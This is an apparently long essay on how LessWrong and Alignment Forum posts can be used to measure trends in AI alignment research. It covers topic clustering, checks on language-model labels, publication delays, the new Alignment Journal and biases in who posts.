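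If the analyst keeps the old clusters as new vocabulary appears, labels stay consistent, but new topics don't get clusters of their own. Posts on emergent misalignment, for example, would be put in whichever 2022 cluster had the most similar wording. If the analyst clusters everything again each year, new topics can emerge, but the boundaries of the old ones change, so this year's "value alignment" may not contain the same kind of work as last year's. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), which sorts papers on language processing into 70 topics, reuses its trained topic model for later papers. This suits its purpose of comparing writing from two periods while holding the mix of topics roughly steady, but someone looking for new topics would need to cluster again.

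Tags can cover a new idea sooner than text methods, because a person can create a tag the day they notice the idea, while a text method needs enough similar posts to form a cluster. Once someone has defined the topic, though, software can search the whole archive for it, including posts written before the topic had a name.

### Letting a language model pick the topic

An analyst can also do that search by giving a language model a post and a list of topics and asking which ones apply. The model can use context to separate posts that vector comparison may confuse, such as one about detecting deception in AI systems and one about deceiving friends.

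Models produce too many topics when they aren't given a list to choose from. *Paper Espresso* (2026) let a model label AI papers freely, with about three labels each, which produced 6,673 different labels. Many were variants of the same thing, so a monthly step merged hundreds of them into 15 to 20 groups. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) had six models propose topics for online posts asking for advice, and another model consolidated the resulting 930 labels into 70. LessWrong's duplicate tags are the same problem on a smaller scale. How the labels are merged influences the result as much as the choice of the number of clusters.

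The most thorough recent attempt to sort alignment posts this way is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field. According to its *Methodology* page, the team collected about 3,300 links, including all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts under the AI tag. A language model removed irrelevant links and assigned the rest to research agendas. The team found "systematic omissions" in the results, so they reviewed and reclassified the links by hand. They also tried automated clustering, but it "wasn't very good".

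People manually checked only the links that had passed a cautious version of the model's filter, so they could correct a wrong label more easily than they could recover a post the model had discarded. The review also contained errors in the works it included. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose research the review covers, pointed out that three of the company's listed works had correct links but invented titles, and that a listed critique of its approach didn't exist and had only a placeholder link. The team had asked 10 friends to review the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts closest to their own work.

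The review's totals are also a poor guide to growth. It had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The team estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have taken the total from 300 to 360. Most of the other 440 links presumably came from what the team calls looking harder. Counts for individual topics are even harder to compare across years, because the team reorganised the categories in 2025 and expects to do so again.

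*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a larger and more automated collection. Its author started with about 350 papers, found around 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude read and tag those it was confident were about AI safety. The database has nearly 4,000 papers but few forum posts, because posts seldom appear in the citation networks the search followed. A topic that researchers discuss mainly on LessWrong would therefore seem smaller than it is. The author is working on adding forum posts, starting from the successor to Kirchner and colleagues' dataset. The author reports no test of the tags.

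### The EA Forum mapping project

In 2025 Brooks and two colleagues, Alejandro Botas and Rob Gordon, downloaded the EA Forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025, up to August, to see what language models could learn from them. Brooks divided the posts into 2, 5, 12, 30 and 60 clusters and published all five versions. This avoids relying on a single number of clusters, and a trend that appears in several versions is less likely to depend on where the boundaries fell. But the team reported no check of whether the posts in each cluster belonged together, and Brooks thought the clusters weren't that interesting by themselves.

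A simpler tool from the project counts keywords by month. In July 2025, "nematode" appeared more often than "existential risk". This may reflect a few prolific users rather than a broad change in what effective altruists care about. One such user, Vasco Grilo, had written 1,134 comments and argues that the welfare of soil animals, which include nematodes, matters enormously. Counting how many people use a word, instead of how often it appears, would show how far the interest had spread.

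Botas had a model grade every fourth post for qualities such as reasoning and use of evidence. To check the grades, he compared them with karma and found that more capable models gave grades that correlated better with it. He acknowledged that karma was a flawed stand-in and that having philosophers grade the same posts would be better. One commenter suspected that the model was responding to tone and complex language, which could also attract karma. Another noticed that a post of news and job listings had scored particularly well for "epistemic quality". Grades tuned to match karma also can't serve as an independent check on it, which is what an analyst would most want from them.

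A follow-up by Brooks and another colleague, *AI discourse analyzed*, used GPT-5 to compare what users of Bluesky and Truth Social think about AI. It reports that some posts cited as evidence were jokes or sarcasm and meant the opposite of what the model inferred. LessWrong also has April Fools' posts, parables, and dialogues in which one character defends a view the author rejects. These are less of a problem for sorting by topic than for judging opinions, but a parable about a king and his advisers may be about corrigibility without using any technical terms.

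### How to check a model's labels

Studies of other material have tested their labels more carefully. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) checked a model's labels against the majority verdict of three people who labelled 150 Reddit posts by hand. The labels were for sentiment, but the same test works for topics. The sample contained 50 posts from each category assigned by an earlier version of the model, so rare categories had enough posts.

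A model's accuracy can vary a lot between categories. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) used a model to sort Reddit posts about creative uses of AI. The model found only 62% of the posts that belonged in the category for seeking interaction with the community. The reported F1 score, which combines this coverage with precision, was 0.67, so precision must have been about 73%. The model's count for this category would therefore be about 15% too low (62/73 ≈ 0.85). Comparing it with the count for a category that the model recognised better would be misleading, even if the same model had sorted every post.

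Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, ran the most extensive checks. They used a model to classify 69,290 conference papers as being about AI safety, AI ethics, reliability or none of these, and had a second model from another company repeat the work on a sample. On whether safety or ethics was a central concern of a paper, the two models agreed 85% of the time. That sounds high, but most papers at that stage passed, so two models answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 72%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

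**kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. One of the researchers then labelled the 131 cases on which the models disagreed and agreed with the study's labels in 96 of them. This check can't catch papers that both models mislabelled in the same way, which is a real risk because language models learn from much of the same text. To find those errors, someone has to read a random sample that includes cases on which the models agree.

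Silva and Oduro call their definitions the main design decision. When they compared their results with another team's classification of some of the same conferences, the ethics labels matched closely, but the other team had found more safety papers because that team also counted work on robustness and explainability. Agreement between models can show that they applied the same definition, but not which definition is right.

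A model may recognise a topic more easily in recent LessWrong posts, where authors use the standard terms, than in posts from 2012. This would exaggerate the topic's growth, just as rising tag coverage does. Measuring accuracy on one sample from the whole archive would hide the problem, so the analyst has to label a sample from each period by hand and measure accuracy separately for each.

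## Work that appears on the forums before or instead of publication

Paper indexes, such as Google Scholar, and forum archives differ most in their coverage of conceptual work. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a 2025 post by the organisers of an alignment conference, conceptual, highly mathematical and long-term alignment research lacked suitable academic journals, and much of it still appeared on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. The organisers were considering starting a journal, so they had a reason to stress this gap. But Kirchner and colleagues also found in 2022 that theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum.

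### What a paper index leaves out

Some of the most popular alignment posts argue about which research is worth doing. In January 2025 John Wentworth posted *The Case Against AI Control Research* (387 points), and in May Neel Nanda posted *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (331 points). Both would be hard to publish as papers because they present no new experiment or theorem. But each assesses the prospects of a whole research area, so someone tracking that area would want to know about the post.

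Research agendas, in which people explain what they plan to study and why, are also hard to publish. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for conceptual and theoretical work, rejects them without review unless they make a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

The forums also record failed work and changes of plan. In March 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts. A simpler method had done better at detecting harmful requests, and the team said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. An index of papers would include the team's earlier work on the tool but might not include these results or the change in priority.

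Criticism in comments is the hardest part to find anywhere else. For example, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 series about trained AI systems that pursue goals of their own, distinguishes the goal a system uses internally from the goal its behaviour seems to serve. The paper version includes this distinction but not the following exchange about it. A commenter doubted that the distinction mattered, since a program trained to play a game acts as if it wants a high score whether or not it searches for good moves. A co-author replied that knowing the internal goal helps predict how the system will fail in new situations, but added that they were "not convinced that I am correct" and were confused about how to classify the game-playing program.

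Another researcher later nominated the series for LessWrong's annual review because it had started a public conversation that barely existed before. The same researcher criticised it heavily, saying that its framework was too narrow, had caused a lot of confusion and tended to lead people to worse research topics. Readers couldn't infer this mixed judgement from a citation count or karma score.

### Four ideas by date

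**Embedded agency began as a series of posts.** Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published the first part of *Embedded Agency* on 29 October 2018, the day the Alignment Forum officially launched. A paper version appeared on arXiv in February 2019. The term was still in use in September 2026, when the Alignment Journal introduced its senior editors and listed the foundations of embedded agency among Vanessa Kosoy's research subjects.

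Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, introduced the *Risks from Learned Optimization* series on the forum on 31 May 2019 and described it as a version of a paper. The paper was on arXiv within a week. Neither record shows the months of research behind the work, so the short delay is little evidence of how long the idea took to develop.

The idea spread much faster on the forum than in the academic literature. An early review of the series found 8 citations on Google Scholar and 62 Alignment Forum posts that linked to it, not counting the series itself. The reviewer was working with Hubinger and hadn't checked the 62 for redundancy, but even half as many would be nearly four times the number of citations. In April 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* explained the idea to a general audience, using the paper as its main source. By August 2026, LessWrong had 433 posts under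 its Inner Alignment tag, which uses the series' name for the problem of giving such a system the right goal.

Paul Christiano published the essay "Prosaic AI alignment" on a personal blog on 19 November 2016, and it seems never to have become a paper. It argues that people might build advanced AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, so alignment researchers should already be working on that case. The essay appeared on the Alignment Forum in November 2018 as part of a series of Christiano's writings, so a chart based on forum dates places it two years late.

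Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, called the essay a foundational text on its tenth anniversary. Morgan S thinks its approach became more or less the standard way of thinking, even though people forgot the original arguments. If so, pingbacks understate its influence, because people rarely link to ideas they take for granted.

Emergent misalignment started as a paper, which appeared on arXiv on 24 February 2025. A four-minute summary posted on LessWrong the next day received 334 points and 92 comments. *Nature* published a version of the paper in January 2026, so an index limited to journals would have been eleven months behind the forum, while one that included arXiv would have been a day ahead.

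| Idea | First public version | On the forums | Paper | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded agency | Forum post, October 2018 | October 2018 | February 2019 | Paper four months after the post |
| Learned optimisation | Forum series, May 2019 | May 2019 | June 2019 | Paper less than a week after the first post |
| Prosaic alignment | Personal blog, November 2016 | November 2018 | None | Forum copy two years after the blog post |
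| Emergent misalignment | Paper, February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Summary one day after the paper |

The typical delay can't be estimated from these four ideas, which are all well known and were chosen because each took a different route. An estimate would require a random sample of posts, and most of those probably never led to a paper.

### Original posts, summaries and links

A simple post count treats the emergent misalignment summary and the first part of *Embedded Agency* as the same kind of thing. One reported research that was already public, while the other was the research. To measure how much new work the forums produce, an analyst needs to separate at least three types of post:

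- An original post contains an argument or result that its author hasn't published before.
- A summary gives a shorter account of work published elsewhere, whether by the same people or by others.
- A link post sends readers to another site, sometimes with the full text copied into the post and sometimes with only a sentence or two.

Counting original posts and summaries together can hide a decline in original work. Suppose a topic has 30 original posts and 10 summaries in one year, and 20 original posts and 30 summaries in the next. The total rises from 40 to 50, although original posts fall by a third. The combined count is still useful as a rough measure of how much material on the topic readers are offered.

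A single work can also inflate a total. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, is available on arXiv, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. The forum version has five posts, one for each section. Anyone who adds up papers, LessWrong posts and Alignment Forum posts will count the work eleven times.

The tags help only a little with this. The AI Alignment Forum's *Academic Papers* tag covers posts "either linking to, or summarizing, formal papers published elsewhere", so it combines two of the three types.

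LessWrong has a separate marker for link posts, but it doesn't reliably identify summaries either. Of the 50 posts from 2025 with the most karma, 14 have the marker. The summary of the emergent misalignment paper doesn't have it, and neither does one of a paper on subliminal learning, in which models pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* does have it because it links to a copy on X, even though the LessWrong post is itself a 29-minute read.

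Post length can at least separate bare links from full copies. For example, the LessWrong post linking to *the void*, a popular essay hosted on Tumblr, is a one-minute read. To find summaries, an analyst could search the opening paragraphs of posts for a link to a paper and check whether the paper came out before the post. The analyst would still need to do some reading to tell summaries from critiques, since both usually start by linking to the work they discuss.

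Post counts miss some original work because LessWrong stores shortform notes, also called quick takes, as comments under one permanent post for each user. Hubinger's are under *evhub's Shortform*, which is dated 11 June 2022 and had 324 comments by November 2026. One of the quick takes had 564 points, more than all but six of the posts published in 2025, while the post that holds them had 13. A post count includes everything Hubinger and others have added there as a single post from 2022.

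### Forum posts as an early signal

A researcher can publish an idea on the forums the day it is ready and get comments within hours, whereas formal review usually takes months. For example, the organisers of ILIAD held their 2024 conference at the end of August and needed more than eight months to publish its nine workshop papers.

Forum posts can also show that researchers are adopting an idea before citations do, as happened with *Risks from Learned Optimization*. An early reviewer thought its citation count was misleading because most of the people the paper had influenced didn't publish often. When many of the people working on a topic publish infrequently, anyone who waits for papers will miss much of the topic's early growth.

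Tracing successful ideas back to the forum overstates how well forum popularity predicts later research. Suppose 50 topics gain popularity on LessWrong in one year, and 10 of them later become substantial areas of published research, as do 2 topics the forum ignored. Then 10 of the 12 successful topics (83%) appeared on the forum early, but only 10 of the 50 popular forum topics (20%) succeeded. The second figure is the relevant one for judging a new surge of posts.

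Nobody seems to have measured that second figure for alignment research. Measuring it would require choosing a rule for selecting topics in advance, such as taking every topic whose posts doubled in 2022, and checking how many had a substantial number of papers three years later. I expect the success rate would be low, because posts take little effort to write and many are attempts to find out whether an idea is worth pursuing. Posts that don't lead to papers can still be useful, since the comments can save someone a year's work on a bad idea.

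The signal also depends on where researchers publish first. *Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that much of the field's early work appeared on the forums and their predecessors, but that by 2025 there was "vastly more" alignment and safety work at machine learning conferences and inside companies, most of it empirical and about near-term problems. Forum counts can't provide much early warning of that work if it reaches the forums only once the paper is out.

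Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), for example, published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. To repeat the 2022 mapping study today, Kirchner would have to collect company blogs too, or rely on somebody posting a summary of each result.

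Conceptual work has other outlets too. In November 2026 the research institute Forethought published Cotton-Barratt (2026), *Three types of automated alignment work*, on its website and in its newsletter. Cotton-Barratt argues that within alignment research, current AI is best suited to designing and running experiments, while conceptual work has different requirements. If that is right, the number of experimental results could soon grow much faster than the number of conceptual arguments. The forums' share of all alignment research would then fall even if people posted as many original ideas as before.

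Forum data seem most useful as an early signal for conceptual topics, because researchers often post about these before writing a paper or without ever writing one. For experimental topics, the data mostly show how readers react to work that is already public.

### The Alignment Journal

According to *AI Alignment Forum*, an article on the EA Forum, the Alignment Forum's founders said that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or a conference. An online forum seemed more promising because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

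In April 2026 the Alignment Journal acknowledged that online publication was extremely fast and that a few works received deep scrutiny, but it called the feedback "extremely uneven". In its view, all but the most popular work often lacked thorough expert review, partly because universities give researchers no credit for reviewing posts.

The journal grew out of the ILIAD proceedings. In its first announcement, it gave priority to work that needs a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. It pays its reviewers, and in April it planned to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. For each accepted paper, a reviewer writes a public summary that explains its strengths, its weaknesses and who should read it.

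MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could submit a paper. At that point the journal's home page listed no published articles and four manuscripts under review. The journal had three of the nine reviewers it needed for them. All four manuscripts are theoretical or conceptual. One examines when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another system's actions even if each reviewer is misaligned, and another reviews the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI.

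One of the manuscripts may have first been mentioned publicly in a LessWrong comment. It extends a theorem that sufficiently capable and general agents must contain a model of their world, so that the theorem also covers agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings. In *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow in the Dovetail programme, described a project to extend results of this kind. The journal's home page doesn't name the authors, so the manuscript could be someone else's. If it is the same project, it appeared on the forum months before it appeared on the journal's site, but post counts don't include comments.

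The journal could lower the forum counts for conceptual work. It requires authors to put a preprint on arXiv or a similar server, so a forum post alone doesn't qualify. A researcher who would once have written a five-part series might now write a paper and a single link post. The forum count would drop from five to one, even though the research would be the same and other experts would have reviewed it.

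Discussion could also move off the forums, because reviewers and authors will debate each paper in private and only the reviewer's summary will become public. An objection that would have started a long comment thread in 2019 might become one sentence in that summary. Comment counts on theoretical topics could therefore fall even if experts were reading the work more closely than before.

The journal could also increase the number of posts, because its organisers plan to announce submissions on the Alignment Forum to attract reviewers, and authors can still post their own summaries. The count would then include more posts about research and perhaps fewer that contain the research itself, which is another reason to count the types of post separately.

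Four manuscripts are too few to have affected the totals much yet, but a few papers could noticeably change the count for a small topic. Agent Foundations gets about 30 tagged posts a year, so losing six to the journal would reduce its count by a fifth.

Much of the work on the forums is unlikely to move to the journal, which seeks claims that would still matter without any particular model or dataset. The journal declines most evaluations of models, as well as reports of what someone found inside a model unless they include a formal claim about what such findings can establish. For now, it is also unlikely to review work on AI governance. These topics should therefore lose few posts to the journal. If posts tagged Agent Foundations fell while posts on these topics held steady, that would be consistent with work moving to the journal, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

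Where speculative philosophy will first appear is harder to predict. In the comments under *An Alignment Journal*, a reader asked whether the journal would take very abstract and speculative work, and conceded that reviewers would find it especially hard to judge. The organisers called this "a big question". The scope they published in September includes moral philosophy and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". An early essay on a new problem often isn't that precise, so its author will probably still post it on a forum first.

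## Whose work and which style of writing the data favour

Where researchers publish depends on their topic, but also on their employer, their country and what their colleagues think of LessWrong. Forum data therefore cover some people's work much better than others'.

### How missing work distorts a count

An analyst who uses forum posts to describe the whole field has a sample that nobody drew at random. The number of posts on a topic depends on how much work people do and how much of it reaches the forum:

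**forum posts = pieces of work × chance that a piece of work becomes a post**

A count misleads about the field when this chance differs by topic. It misleads about trends when the chance changes over time. The first two rows of this invented example show the first problem, and the last two show the second:

| | Pieces of work | Chance of a post | Forum posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent foundations | 100 | 60% | 60 |
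| Robustness, same year | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Interpretability, earlier year | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Interpretability, later year | 150 | 20% | 30 |

Robustness, the study of keeping models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs, is the subject of twice as much work as agent foundations but half as many forum posts. Work on interpretability grows by half while the number of forum posts about it falls by a quarter.

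If the chance that a piece of work is posted differs by topic but stays constant over time, each topic's post count grows at the same rate as its work. The trend in total posts can still be wrong, because topics whose work is usually posted count for more. Suppose 15% of robustness work and 60% of agent foundations work is posted. If robustness doubles from 200 to 400 pieces of work and agent foundations stays at 100, total work grows by 67%, from 300 to 500, but total posts grow by only 33%, from 90 to 120.

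If the chance that researchers post their work falls by the same proportion for every topic, all the counts drop but each topic's share of posts stays the same. This is a good reason to report shares when researchers in general seem to be posting less.

An analyst can estimate the share of published work on a topic that appears on the forums by taking a random sample of papers from another source and checking how many were also posted on the forums. If 12 of 40 were, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. Sixty forum posts would then correspond to about 200 pieces of work, with a range of about 130 to 330. The method doesn't work for unpublished research, because there is no list to sample from.

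### The dispute over Alignment Forum membership

The Alignment Forum adds a second filter by restricting which posts appear there. In 2021 a PhD student who worked on interpretability complained about this process in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student reported applying for membership three times and never getting a reply. The student's co-author, Owen Shen, was already a member and contacted a moderator, who suggested posting their review of interpretability research on LessWrong and having it promoted. They published it from Shen's account instead, so the student couldn't answer comments on the Alignment Forum copy.

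The student thought the forum was losing productive contributors and that other researchers would take AI safety less seriously if they learned how closed the forum was. The student also found it strange that people gained access through a site about rationality, since many people who work on AI safety don't belong to that community.

A moderator apologised for the experience and called the student's inability to comment a bug, but defended the membership system. When the team was setting up the forum, the researchers it consulted had an "almost universal consensus" that they wouldn't take part in an open online forum because most were of such low quality, so for them the restriction was nearly the whole point. The moderator compared membership to being a curator, since members can promote other people's work, and said most people with posts on the forum weren't members.

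The team had considered alternatives. People it spoke to expected anyone who failed a trial membership to be angry or disappointed. A submission queue would delay replies to authors, and the moderator estimated that explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff. A completely separate forum might fail to attract enough people to survive, as earlier attempts had.

Much of the disagreement was about what makes a forum open. The moderator cared whether anyone could submit work, and thought the Alignment Forum had a lower bar than most journals. The student wanted to join a discussion without waiting for somebody to approve each contribution, and had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there. Both descriptions seem accurate. The moderator's definition matters more for counting posts, but an academic who finds the conference easier may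 never submit a post to the forum.

Later in the exchange, the moderator said the team might have a "blindspot" about transparency research, a term that then covered much of interpretability. This research was easier to publish in existing computer science venues than agent foundations work, and much of it had therefore happened out of the moderators' view. The moderator had recently come to think it was more important and expected that the policy might change. If members and moderators then promoted more interpretability posts to the Alignment Forum, its count of them would have risen even if the number on LessWrong had not.

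The submission route for non-members, which opened in August 2021, addressed part of the complaint but didn't settle what the forum was for. In another discussion, a team member said the Alignment Forum was never meant to be the central place for all alignment discussion, and wished there were another forum now that the field was much bigger. They also raised the possibility of renaming the Alignment Forum or even closing it.

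### Reputation, employers and borders

The student also worried about reputation, because academics would see a review that appeared only on LessWrong as a contribution to a rationality site. The student reported that candidates for professorships avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks because they expected to lose the offer if they did. The moderator agreed that the association with LessWrong carried some risk but thought the risk was worth taking. In 2022 another member of the team said people could link to the Alignment Forum copy of a post professionally without having to explain LessWrong's stranger topics.

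Outside scholars sometimes treat LessWrong as a cultural curiosity, so a young academic might reasonably prefer to publish elsewhere. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), for example, introduces the site through earlier research on its "implicitly religious" thought experiments, such as Roko's Basilisk, in which a future AI punishes people who didn't help to create it.

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk also separated themselves from academia, building their own intellectual ecosystem and leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. An academic who wants to avoid LessWrong can take interpretability or robustness research to a machine learning conference, but agent foundations research has had fewer other venues. Reluctance to post therefore probably keeps more interpretability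 and robustness work than agent foundations work out of the data.

Nobody seems to have measured how this reluctance has changed since 2021. Working on AI safety may now be less of a risk to an academic career, which would make academics more willing to post. But conferences have also become more welcoming to safety research, so academics have less need of a forum.

Companies have other reasons to hold work back, including commercial confidentiality and the risk that findings could help someone do harm. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level scheme for disclosing safety research that allows for both. Even published papers may leave a lot out. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, only one met Navaie's criterion for transparency. With only ten papers and one person judging them, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

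Company policies can also cause sudden changes in post counts. Suppose one company's staff write 20 of a topic's 50 posts a year. If the company starts requiring lengthy approval for each post and its staff stop posting, the count falls by 40%, even though the research continues. An analyst who can match account names to employers could detect this by comparing the trend with and without posts by that company's staff.

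Some of the missing work is public but on other sites. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used AI safety documents to create test questions about how an AI should behave. Its main set had 53 documents from Anthropic's blog, 33 from the blog of Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies AI control), 25 essays by Joe Carlsmith, 24 podcast transcripts and the scenario *AI 2027*. The forums were not among the listed sources, so a team can now assemble 136 documents about AI risk without going to the forums for them. Forum users may still have seen some of the material, since Carlsmith's essays also appear on LessWrong.

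Language and country probably matter too. Both forums are in English, so research written in Chinese or Japanese enters the data only if someone posts a translation or summary. Matt Clifford, who chairs the British research agency ARIA, visited China before an international summit on AI safety and found that people there wanted to discuss much the same risks "you would see in a LessWrong post". He didn't know how far LessWrong had influenced them. Interest in a topic can therefore grow in China without increasing the number of forum posts about it.

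Private discussion is the hardest part to estimate, and it has changed over time. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, in 2017 the field depended mainly on personal conversations with a few core researchers, and learning the field from public material was practically impossible or took more than 200 hours. By 2020, Lightcone says, 20 to 30 hours of reading the best LessWrong posts was enough for many people. Lightcone runs LessWrong, so it has an interest in this account. If the account is roughly right, some of the growth in posts between those years came from people writing down what they had previously discussed in private.

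On a smaller scale, discussion can move between formats within LessWrong. One reader thought that most of the interesting discussion in September 2025 was in quick takes, which post counts miss. The same reader thought it had moved back to full posts during Inkhaven, so part of November's rise in posts may have been a change of format.

### Essays for people who know the background

A technical report can do well on LessWrong, but it competes for votes with writing that far more people can enjoy. Judging by their titles, the six leading posts of December 2025 were mostly personal or argumentative essays, along with a fundraiser, and none reported an experiment.

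The software has also favoured single authors. In 2021 people listed as co-authors couldn't edit their own posts, because the site's team hadn't built different levels of access for them. This is a bigger nuisance for a large team revising a paper than for two people writing an essay, and it may have contributed to the concentration of authorship that Kirchner's team found in alignment foundations.

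Posts also tend to cite less than papers do. In the 2022 discussion about the surge in AI posts, one reader said that most LessWrong posts neither cited earlier work nor explained how they related to it. When a post seemed familiar, the reader couldn't tell whether its author had something new to add, wanted to explain an old idea better, or had unknowingly reinvented it, and usually gave up at that point. The reader suggested that AI posts be required to say what they built on.

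A member of the team had considered a standard format for alignment posts, like that of scientific papers, but worried that it might constrain writers without improving their posts. Another user wanted to cite more papers but found formatting references a chore, and asked for software to suggest them.

This habit inflates post counts and lowers pingback counts. If three people independently propose the same idea, the post count rises by three, although the field has gained only one idea. An author who builds on an earlier post without linking to it leaves no pingback, so pingbacks work best for ideas with a well-known name and an obvious post to link to.

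Authors also assume a shared vocabulary and much background reading. In one thread, a user listed several posts as deserving more attention. Another replied that one of them was bad and that there was no point in repeating a familiar argument with an author who hadn't read "pretty basic material" such as *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The first user withdrew the recommendation. The post may well have been bad, but the exchange shows how an outsider can lose votes for not knowing the site's standard texts.

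The team has sometimes wanted this kind of selection. The member who wished for another forum also preferred to read about interpretability from people who had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. This member thought the work benefited from understanding probability, causality and the philosophy of science in a way that wasn't standard among machine learning researchers, though people could acquire that understanding elsewhere. A reader who agrees might see higher karma for such authors as a sign that voting works. But the same result could get a lower score if an outsider wrote it up in unfamiliar terms.

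The number of AI posts also affects who votes on them. When AI posts surged in 2022, some readers began skipping them or visiting the site less often, but one long-time user came almost entirely for AI. If the remaining readers are mainly enthusiasts like this one, AI posts can keep their average karma even though fewer members see them.

Vote counts may favour established authors. One user reported skimming more and reading fewer posts by newcomers because so many recent posts were poor. If others do the same, newcomers' posts will collect fewer votes than equally good posts by established authors, and a topic that attracts mostly newcomers will look less popular than it is.

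### Who takes part

The best information about LessWrong's users comes from a census that volunteers run in most years. LessWrong's *Surveys* page says the 2025 census opened on 7 December 2025 but lists no results from it, so the latest results are those published in March 2025 from the 2024 census.

Only 279 people took part, compared with 558 a year earlier and 3,083 in 2016. The organiser, who posts as Screwtape, attributed the drop partly to having promoted the census less, so it is poor evidence that the site had lost users. Because people chose whether to answer, the percentages describe the respondents better than they describe everyone who reads or posts:

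| Characteristic | Respondents |
|---|---:|
| Male at birth | 92% |
| Live in the United States | 49% |
| Work in or study computing, including AI | 58% |
| Work in or study AI specifically | 15% |
| Teach at a university or similar institution | 3% |
| Have read at least three quarters of the Sequences | 55% |
| Consider themselves part of the AI alignment community | 24% |
| Have never posted or commented | 33% |

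Census respondents had a median age of 31, and about two thirds lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. India had three respondents. China and the other countries missing from the published list had at most two each. The census was in English, so it would have missed people who read the site with a translator and didn't want to fill in a long form.

Another 29% said they were "sorta" part of the alignment community, which leaves nearly half who weren't part of it. They can still vote on alignment posts, so when a post on corrigibility gets 200 points on LessWrong, many of those points may come from programmers who find the subject interesting but don't work on it. The Alignment Forum's separate karma score is a better guide to what researchers think.

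About 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the front page. Screwtape doubted that this was true of users in general and thought active members were more likely to take the census. If so, people who only read the site are an even larger group than the table suggests, and they affect neither post counts nor karma.

The most common way respondents had found LessWrong was through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction (22%), which helps to explain the shared vocabulary. A researcher who came to alignment through a machine learning degree has probably read different things. Some users also saw the site's narrowness as a problem. Screwtape's summary of the written complaints, produced with a language model, lists insularity, too much AI, the site's reputation and a perspective centred on the San Francisco Bay Area, but doesn't give the number of people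 who made each complaint.

The demographics of the respondents changed little between 2022 and 2024. In *2022 Survey Results*, 51% of the 186 respondents lived in the United States. The share of women was 11.5% in 2022 and 8.4% in 2024, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance.

The imbalance between men and women may not set the site apart from the alignment field either. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report on a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, run by their company, AE Studio. Most of the groups they compared had roughly nine men for every woman, not far from the eleven to one in the LessWrong census. However, the two surveys may have reached some of the same people, so they may not be fully independent.

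### How much of the field the forums reach

There is also good evidence that the forums reach many of the people who matter to the field. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed people in areas such as AI safety about what had led them into their work or made them better at it. It got about 200 responses in 2020 and 350 in 2023.

In 2020 the funder divided each organisation's costs by its estimated influence on the respondents. Each point of influence cost $46 for LessWrong, $88 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and the EA Forum combined. Among the five results that Lightcone Infrastructure published, only SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run programme, had a lower cost per point than LessWrong.

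In 2023, respondents chose the four influences that had mattered most to them. About 40 (11%) named LessWrong apart from Yudkowsky's writing, and about 45 (13%) named Yudkowsky's writing. Since much of his writing is on LessWrong, the share who named the site or his writing could be as high as 24% if nobody named both. About 125 (36%) named 80,000 Hours.

Eli Rose, who worked on the funder's grants in this area, considered the surveys good evidence that the two forums had greatly influenced people's careers and work in AI safety. Rose also called the forums the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of subjects such as AI safety research agendas. Rose had worked on earlier grants to Lightcone, but didn't feel personally indebted to LessWrong and had felt less at home with its culture.

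The surveys also have a selection problem, because Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite and aimed for people whose work it considered especially promising. In 2020 it also gave more weight to respondents whose future work it expected to have more impact. Open Philanthropy had supported LessWrong, so it might have known more people from LessWrong's circles than from, say, university robustness labs. Rose also acknowledged that the surveys would be poor at detecting harm, because the people who received them had mostly had good experiences. Open Philanthropy would have been unlikely to invite someone whom the forums had put off alignment research.

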